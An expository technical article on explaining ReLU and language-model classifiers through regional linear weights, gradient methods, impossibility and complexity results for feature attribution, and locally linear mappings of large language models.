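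Kim and colleagues propose a different cause. They think networks do not filter out irrelevant features, which pass through the ReLUs along with the relevant ones and so receive nonzero gradients. To test this, they replaced a 10-by-10-pixel corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same patch of random values and trained a convolutional network on the modified images. The patch could not help distinguish the classes because it was identical in every image. Accuracy barely changed, but the gradients on the patch were still clearly nonzero.

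They conclude that gradients can be "untruthful", which goes a little too far. Changing the patch probably would change the score, as the gradient implies. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so filters that detect useful edges in the middle of the image also respond in the corner. The gradient describes the network correctly, but it doesn't show how the classes differ. A pattern would avoid the false impression that the patch differs between classes, because a pixel that never varies has zero covariance with any score.

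Another of their experiments tested each method by removing the pixels it ranked highest, training new networks on the damaged images and measuring their accuracy. A better ranking puts more useful pixels first, so removing them lowers accuracy more. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed, so lower is better.

| Ranking of pixels | Area under the curve |
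|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 |
| Gradient | 0.557 |
| Gradient averaged over nearby inputs | 0.554 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.541 |
| Kim and colleagues' own method | 0.539 |

Ranking by the gradient was no better than ranking at random, which is evidence against the idea that every bright speck is important. But the range of scores is small, and new networks can make up for lost pixels by using others that the original network ignored. Kim and colleagues also say they thresholded the competing maps in their quantitative tests. If they did so here, many pixels would have tied at zero, making those rankings more random.

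Kim and colleagues' method discards the contributions of less important units in every layer, so its results are no longer the network's regional weights. Another way to reduce the clutter is to change the network. Making the coat and pullover network non-negative and sparse removed most of the clutter with almost no loss of accuracy, and Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs had cleaner gradients. These results suggest that networks can work without much of the clutter.

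### Averaging over nearby inputs

If the clutter comes from jumps between regions, averaging should remove it. A method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, calculates the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the average. In a piecewise-linear network every one of these gradients is a regional weight vector, so the result is

Σ_r P(r)·w_r

where w_r is the weight vector of region r and P(r) is the probability that a noisy copy lands there. For the zigzag score, averaging evenly over an interval of length 0.1 gives a slope between 1.9 and 2.1 instead of 12 or −8.

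The same averaging also removes real detail. With independent normal noise, the average gradient is always the slope of the best-fitting linear function, so averaging turns an exact regional explanation into one very close to LIME's. In the eight-point network, it shrinks the weight on x1 towards zero as the noise gets wider, as the linear surrogates did.

Averaging weights across regions can't distinguish a meaningless zigzag from a bend that the classification depends on, because in both cases the weights change sign from one region to the next.

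Kim and colleagues' results suggest that jumps are only part of the problem. The averaged gradients still gave noticeable weight to the random patch and performed barely better than plain gradients in the retraining test. Averaging removes only what varies from region to region, so if the filters respond to the patch in much the same way in every region, the average will keep that response.

### Separating signal from clutter

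A useful test is to retrain the network several times from different random starting weights. The regions will differ between networks, so we cannot match them up, but we can compare the weights that each network applies to the same test image. If these weights consist of a part common to all the networks and an independent part of the same size in each, the correlation between two networks' weights equals the common part's share of the variance. If the correlation is 0.25, three quarters of the variance in any one network's weights is specific to that network. Averaging the weights from 20 networks would raise the common share to 87 per cent.

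For coats and pullovers, this would show how much of the detail in the network's weights is reproducible. If the correlation were low, the rest of the detail could still be useful, since two networks can rely on different but equally good pixels. Even a high correlation would not prove that the detail describes the classes. Wilming and colleagues regard the stability of a map as secondary, which is reasonable because every good classifier of their data uses the suppressor in the same way.

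To test whether the fine detail is useful, we could slightly blur the weights of the largest region, choose the bias again on the training images, and measure accuracy on test images in that region. If accuracy stays the same, the fine detail contributed nothing to the decisions there, and if it falls, at least some of the detail was necessary. An advantage over deleting pixels is that no image moves into another region. Srinivas and Fleuret found that when they blacked out the highest-ranked pixels of photographs, several methods changed the output about as much as random deletion did, apparently because the black pixels themselves disrupted the network's classification.

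This test would keep a suppressor, because removing it makes predictions worse. To find out whether weights reveal class differences, we need data in which we already know the differences.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on a benchmark of this kind, XAI-TRIS, which has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image shows small block shapes against random noise. In some versions the noise is smoothed, which correlates background pixels with shape pixels, so the background pixels can act as suppressors. In one task the class depends on the combination of signs of two shapes, and in another the shapes move and rotate. They trained networks to at least 90 per cent accuracy and compared each explanation with the known positions of the shapes.

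PatternLocal came closest on both of these tasks, ahead of LIME, plain gradients and integrated gradients, but two simple edge detectors did as well or better on the task with moving shapes and smoothed noise. Edge detectors use only the image, not the network, so a high score on planted features does not show that a method explains the network. The edge detectors lost their advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, which have no sharp edges. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings on validation images with known answers, which nobody would have for real data.

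In the toy problem, neither s1 nor s2 alone gives any information about the class, because the class depends only on the sign of their product. Someone who checked the features one at a time for differences between the classes would therefore dismiss x1 and x2 along with the suppressor. Researchers can distinguish x1 and x2 from the suppressor only because they made the data.

To test Chu and colleagues' claim, we would need to plant a difference between the classes that reverses within them. We could add a small square to every picture of a coat or pullover. Among dark clothes, the square would be brighter for coats than for pullovers, and among light clothes it would be darker for coats. Its average brightness would then be the same in both classes, so a global model should give it a weight near zero. A network that uses the square should have regional weights of opposite signs for dark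 and light clothes. We could also add the same random amount of brightness to this square and to a second one elsewhere in the picture, which would make the second square a suppressor. Both squares should then stand out in the regional weights, but only the first in the regional patterns. If the network's accuracy showed that it had learned to use the squares, but their weights did not stand out from the others, the regional weights would have failed to reveal a local difference that the network was using.

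## What this means for accurate networks

Chu and colleagues based their claim about coats and pullovers on networks with 10 hidden units, which classified 87 per cent of the test images correctly. Good convolutional networks now classify more than 95 per cent of Fashion-MNIST test images correctly, even though they must choose among all ten classes.

On the 6,000 test images of coats and pullovers, logistic regression made about 966 mistakes and the ordinary network about 792. A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy would make 300. The network therefore achieved only about a quarter of the improvement over logistic regression that such a classifier would, and the weights responsible for the other three quarters could look quite different.

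### Does accuracy cost readability?

Chu and colleagues attribute the clutter to the ordinary network's higher accuracy, but their constrained network avoided most of it with almost no loss of accuracy. Cong and colleagues' logistic model tree was slightly more accurate than their network on clothing but less accurate on handwritten digits.

Adversarial training, which trains networks to resist small malicious changes to their inputs, also tends to give them cleaner gradients. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies in which people could often interpret the gradients of such networks.

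A short calculation suggests why. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the largest possible change in the score within a region is

ε(|w1| + |w2| + … + |wd|)

With 784 pixels, weights of only 0.01 each and an ε of 0.1, this comes to 0.78. Small scattered weights therefore make a network easy to attack, and adversarial training discourages them much as a sparsity constraint does.

The same calculation shows how readability can reduce accuracy. Suppose 400 pixels are each 0.02 brighter on average in coats than in pullovers, with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2. Any one of these pixels classifies only 52 per cent of images correctly, but their sum classifies 84 per cent. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.02 can give coats the average sum of pullovers and vice versa, which cuts the accuracy to 16 per cent. A network that resists this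 attack has to ignore these pixels. This makes its weights cleaner but lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, unless they contain stronger evidence.

How much is lost therefore depends on the share of the class difference that consists of many faint cues. There may be few faint cues that matter for distinguishing coats from pullovers, at least for a network with 10 hidden units.

Günther and colleagues also point to image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature, meaning their gradients change slowly as the input changes. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only at the boundaries between regions, so low curvature would correspond to small differences in weights between neighbouring regions. High accuracy therefore doesn't seem to require weights that change sharply from region to region.

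### Explanations that add up to the output

Even readable weights explain the network in only one linear region. To learn how the whole network separates two classes, we would have to combine explanations from many regions, and some kinds of explanation are poorly suited to this.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any method that is both complete and linear, including the popular integrated gradients and Shapley values, can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the model's output, measured from a baseline. It is linear if it explains the sum of two models by the sum of their explanations. The theorems also assume that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. They apply to common tasks such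 as describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding features that it should not rely on, and advising people how to change a decision.

Two functions of one feature show how a complete explanation can miss local behaviour:

g(x) = x

h(x) = 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 2)

The functions g and h are both 0 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 3. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives x a value of 3 for both functions, because a complete method must attribute the whole change in output to the only feature. But a small increase in x from 3 raises g and lowers h.

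Regional weights distinguish g from h, since the weight is 1 for g and −1 for h. The theorems do not cover these weights, because they need not add up to the output. However, they have the opposite weakness, which is that they can mispredict the effect of changes that leave the region. For example, using the weight of −1 to predict h when x is reduced from 3 to 0 gives 6, but h actually falls to 0.

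Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the example, it is enough to evaluate each function at 3.1, where g gives 3.1 and h gives 2.9. In Chu and colleagues' clothing networks, a straight line crosses at most 27 regions, so the effect of changing one pixel in one image has at most 27 straight pieces, and we could calculate all of them. This would give the exact effect of that pixel in that image, but not in other images.

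### What one explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask how much we learn about a model from an explanation. They start with the set of functions that the model could be, given what we already know about it. Learning the model's output for one input rules out some of these functions, and learning the explanation may rule out more.

Ruling out a few odd functions is not enough, so they measure the size of the remaining set by its Rademacher complexity, which is its ability to fit random labels. Draw n inputs at random and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the function f in the set with the largest value of

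(1/n) Σ_i (label_i × f(x_i))

The Rademacher complexity is the average of this maximum over all draws and coin tosses. An explanation is *informative* if it makes the complexity strictly smaller.

If we know that the model is linear, its weights and one output determine the whole function, so only one candidate remains and the complexity falls to zero. But if we know only that the model is differentiable and stays within some small distance of a linear function, its gradient at one input is uninformative, because the function may have tiny, steep wiggles. For any random labels, we can take the function that fits them best and change its gradient at the explained input without changing its values at the labelled inputs.

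Günther and colleagues say that similar results hold for piecewise-linear functions. A construction with four ReLUs makes this plausible. Let t be the input's position along some direction, measured from the input that we want to explain, and add to the network's score

−s·ReLU(t + 2δ) + 2s·ReLU(t + δ) − 2s·ReLU(t − δ) + s·ReLU(t − 2δ)

This is zero at t = 0 and everywhere beyond a distance of 2δ, but its slope at t = 0 is s. Four extra hidden units can therefore change the regional weights by any amount in a chosen direction while altering the score only inside a strip as thin as we like. If we don't know how wide the region is, its weights tell us nothing dependable about other inputs. (A network with only 10 hidden units has much less room for such tricks, and knowing its size is itself useful information.)

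There are two ways to make gradients informative. One is to know that the model is simple. Günther and colleagues prove that limits on both the gradient's size and its rate of change are enough, but a limit on size alone is not. The other is to report the gradient with a radius within which it is guaranteed to change only slowly, which they prove works for differentiable functions with gradients of limited size.

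That proof does not apply directly to a ReLU network, which isn't differentiable at the boundaries between its regions, but a simpler argument works. The weights are constant inside a region, so the distance to the nearest boundary can serve as the radius. For the point (1,2) in the eight-point network, this distance is 1, so every point within it has the score x2 − x1. No other function with the same explanation and radius can fit different labels there.

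The radius can also guarantee that a *counterfactual*, an input with a different class, is the closest one. Most software searches for a counterfactual near the original input but may miss a closer one. Günther and colleagues show that counterfactuals found this way are uninformative for large sets of functions, whereas the closest counterfactual is informative because all nearer points have the same class as the original input. For (1,2), the score is 1 and the weight vector has length √2, so the regional classifier's decision boundary is 1/√2 = 0.71 away, at (1.5, 1.5). Since this distance is less than the radius of 1, no other region can contain a closer counterfactual.

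An explanation counts as informative if it reduces complexity at all, so we may still learn very little from it. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the amount of information. For a regional explanation, a reasonable measure is the share of real inputs that fall in the region. By this measure, the weights and bias of the largest region in the constrained coat and pullover network explain nearly everything the network does with its training images, while most regional explanations in the FICO credit network cover a single case.

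One objection is that local explanations are only meant to account for one decision, so they need not apply to others. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods already examine how the model behaves at other points, and that a method cannot be judged from isolated explanations. The objection seems fair for a borrower who wants to know how the network calculated her score. The weights and bias of her region describe that calculation correctly even if no other borrower falls in that region. But that description does not help someone who wants to know how coats differ from pullovers, since that question is about many images.

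Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations are suitable for this, unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. A lender using a ReLU network could at least supply the boundaries of the linear region that contains the borrower's input.

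With those boundaries, exact explanations can be combined, as in OpenBox's list of regional classifiers. But the list may still be too long to read, and some questions about it take too long to answer.

### Easy for one input, hard for all of them

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compare how hard it is to answer the same question for one input and for a whole model. They consider models whose features are each 0 or 1.

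One of their questions is whether a given set of features determines the class. A set does this for one input if the class stays the same when we fix these features at their values and change the others in any way. It does this for the whole model if the same is true for every input.

A linear model with four features shows the difference. Let the score be

6·x1 + 10·x2 + 14·x3 + x4 − 15.5

with a positive score for class A. For the input (1,0,1,0), the score is 4.5. To check whether x1 and x3 settle the class, we set the other two features to the values that lower the score most, which are both 0. The score stays at 4.5, so x1 and x3 are enough. This check is just as simple with a thousand features.

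The features x1, x2 and x3 determine the class for every input, even though x4 has a nonzero weight. The feature x4 could change the class only if the first three terms added up to between 14.5 and 15.5, but their possible sums are 0, 6, 10, 14, 16, 20, 24 and 30. If we change the constant from −15.5 to −16.5, x4 matters when x1 and x2 are 1 and x3 is 0, because the sum is then 16.

Three features have eight combinations, but 60 have about 10^18. Bassan and colleagues prove that the question for the whole model is coNP-complete, so no method is likely to answer it quickly in every case as the number of features grows. Such a question about a model can be hard to answer even when the model's single weight vector is easy to write down.

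The table gives their results for five questions. "Easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. "Hard" means NP-complete or coNP-complete, and "harder" means complete for the next level of difficulty. The counting problems, which are #P-complete, are probably harder still. A feature is necessary if changing it alone can change the class, and redundant if it belongs to no minimal set that determines the class.

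| Question | Linear model: one input | Linear model: all inputs | ReLU network: one input | ReLU network: all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set settle the class? | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Is there such a set with at most k features? | Easy | Hard | Harder | Hard |
| Is this feature necessary? | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Is this feature redundant? | Hard | Hard | Harder | Hard |
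| How often does the class stay the same if we fix this set? | Counting | Counting | Counting | Counting |

For ReLU networks, it is easier to find a small set of features that is sufficient for every input than one that is sufficient for a single input, because a single input can have exponentially many minimal sets, while the whole model has only one. To see why the model has only one, suppose that two sets, S and T, each determine the class of every input. Let x and y be two inputs that agree on the features S and T share. We can then build a third input that matches x on S and y on T. This input must have the same class as both x and y, so x and y have the same class, and the shared features are sufficient on their own.

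There is only one minimal set, so we can find it by going through the features one at a time, in any order, and removing each one that isn't needed to determine the class. Checking whether a feature is needed is still hard for a ReLU network, but verification software can sometimes do it. With 784 pixels, we would need 784 checks. The set may be disappointingly large, because it has to include every pixel that could affect the class of any conceivable input, including images that look nothing like clothes. In most image networks, that is probably nearly every pixel.

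The results for linear models are also less discouraging than they sound. If the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, we can list the possible sums one feature at a time, discarding duplicates, and the list stays manageable. If each feature can take any value between 0 and 1, the possible sums fill an interval, and we only have to check its ends. Greyscale pixels come close to this case. (Bassan and colleagues say that many of their results extend to real-valued features, not all of them.)

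Regions also help with the ReLU network. If we fix some pixels and let the others take any brightness that keeps the image in the same region, finding the lowest possible score is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. A network with 10 hidden units has at most 1,024 activation patterns, so for one image we could solve this problem for every pattern and get an answer for the entire input space. With 128 units, there are too many possible patterns to do this. The theorems describe how the work grows as the problem gets larger, so they do not rule out answering these questions for the small networks in Chu and colleagues' experiments.

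### Do language models have linear regions?

Most large language models have no linear regions, because they use operations that are not piecewise linear. Attention combines information from the vectors that represent tokens (words or parts of words), using weights that also depend on those vectors, so it effectively multiplies the input by functions of itself. Normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its size. Many models also use smooth activation functions, whose slope changes continuously instead of at a few boundaries.

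The calculation for one input can still be written as a linear map. This approach began with ReLU networks without biases, where multiplying the gradient by the input gives exactly the output (Arcadia Science, 2025). *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extends it to models such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Golden runs the model on a prompt and then freezes the parts of the calculation that make it nonlinear. He holds the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their values for that prompt. The activation function Swish multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^−x), so he freezes 1/(1 + e^−x) and keeps x as a variable. The remaining calculation is linear and gives one matrix for each token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector, with a relative error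 of about one in a million at ordinary precision. In a revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, he reports an error below 10^−13 at double precision.

This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because infinitely many matrices turn one given vector into another. Golden's map has to match the network at only one point, whereas a regional classifier has to match it throughout a region. Golden acknowledges that the map would be extremely different a short distance away, and that the model is not piecewise linear.

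Frozen weights also do not show how the output would respond to a change in the input. Freezing a ReLU's on or off state leaves its slope unchanged, but freezing Swish's weight can change even the sign of the slope. At x = −2, the frozen weight is 0.12 and the true slope is −0.09, so a small increase in x would lower the output, although the frozen weight implies the opposite.

Golden argues that whether the map holds for nearby inputs matters less for language models, since their inputs are always tokens, not points between them. This is a reasonable defence of using the map to describe one calculation. But the map doesn't show what would happen if we replaced one word with another, because the new prompt would need a new map.

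The maps provide some clues about how models build predictions. Golden breaks each matrix into simpler parts, each of which responds to one input direction and contributes one output direction. A few parts account for most of each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", one Llama model predicted "Golden", and words related to the leading parts included "bridge", "highway" and "exit". The words related to these parts were unintelligible in early layers and became relevant in later ones.

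He also used a map from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to alter responses to other prompts. One model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and another added the bridge to a trip to the Grand Canyon. These pilot results come from a few selected prompts, but they suggest that a map can transfer a concept to other prompts, even though it is exact only for the prompt that produced it.

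Such a map covers only one text, like the weights of a region that contains one example, but it isn't known to hold even in a small neighbourhood of that text. To compare two classes of text, we would have to compute maps for many texts and test whether they have something in common. The same problem arises in piecewise-linear networks such as Sattelberg and colleagues' digit classifiers, where images rarely share a region.

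### What to report

An analyst who uses regional weights to explain a class difference should report the weights as the difference between the two class vectors, together with the bias. The analyst should also report the number of examples of each class in the region, how well the region's classifier performs inside and outside the region, and the best global linear model they can find.

The published figures cover most of such a report for two real networks. The table compares these networks with the right-hand region of the eight-point network. The figures for coats and pullovers come from the constrained network, and all figures are for training data.

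| | Eight points | Coats and pullovers | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the region | 4 of 8 | 7,874 of 8,000 | 2,303 of 6,568 |
| Region's classifier, inside the region | 4 of 4 correct | 89.4% correct | AUC 0.791 |
| Region's classifier, all examples | 6 of 8 correct | At least 88.0% correct | AUC 0.834 |
| Separate linear model, all examples | 7 of 8 correct | 84.7% correct | AUC 0.854 |
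| Whole network, all examples | 8 of 8 correct | 89.4% correct | AUC 0.848 |

In the eight-point example, the region's classifier does no better than guessing when applied outside its region, because its weight on x1 reflects a pattern that holds only on one side.

For coats and pullovers, the region's classifier is the best global linear model in the table, so presenting its weights as a local explanation would be misleading. An analyst who compared the network only with logistic regression would overestimate how much the network gains from having several regions. The analyst can avoid this by also fitting a global model in other ways, such as with the hinge loss, and by applying the classifiers from the largest regions to all the data.

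The separate linear model for home loans is the logistic regression that Sudjianto and colleagues fitted to the middle-quality borrowers. It ranks the whole training set slightly better than the network does, so a lender could use it as the main explanation of who defaults and add regional weights for borrowers whom the two models rank very differently.

If nearly every example has its own region, the analyst can group similar weight vectors and report the same figures for each group. The report should also give the accuracy lost by grouping, which was about 17 percentage points for the 152-layer network with ten average weight vectors per digit.
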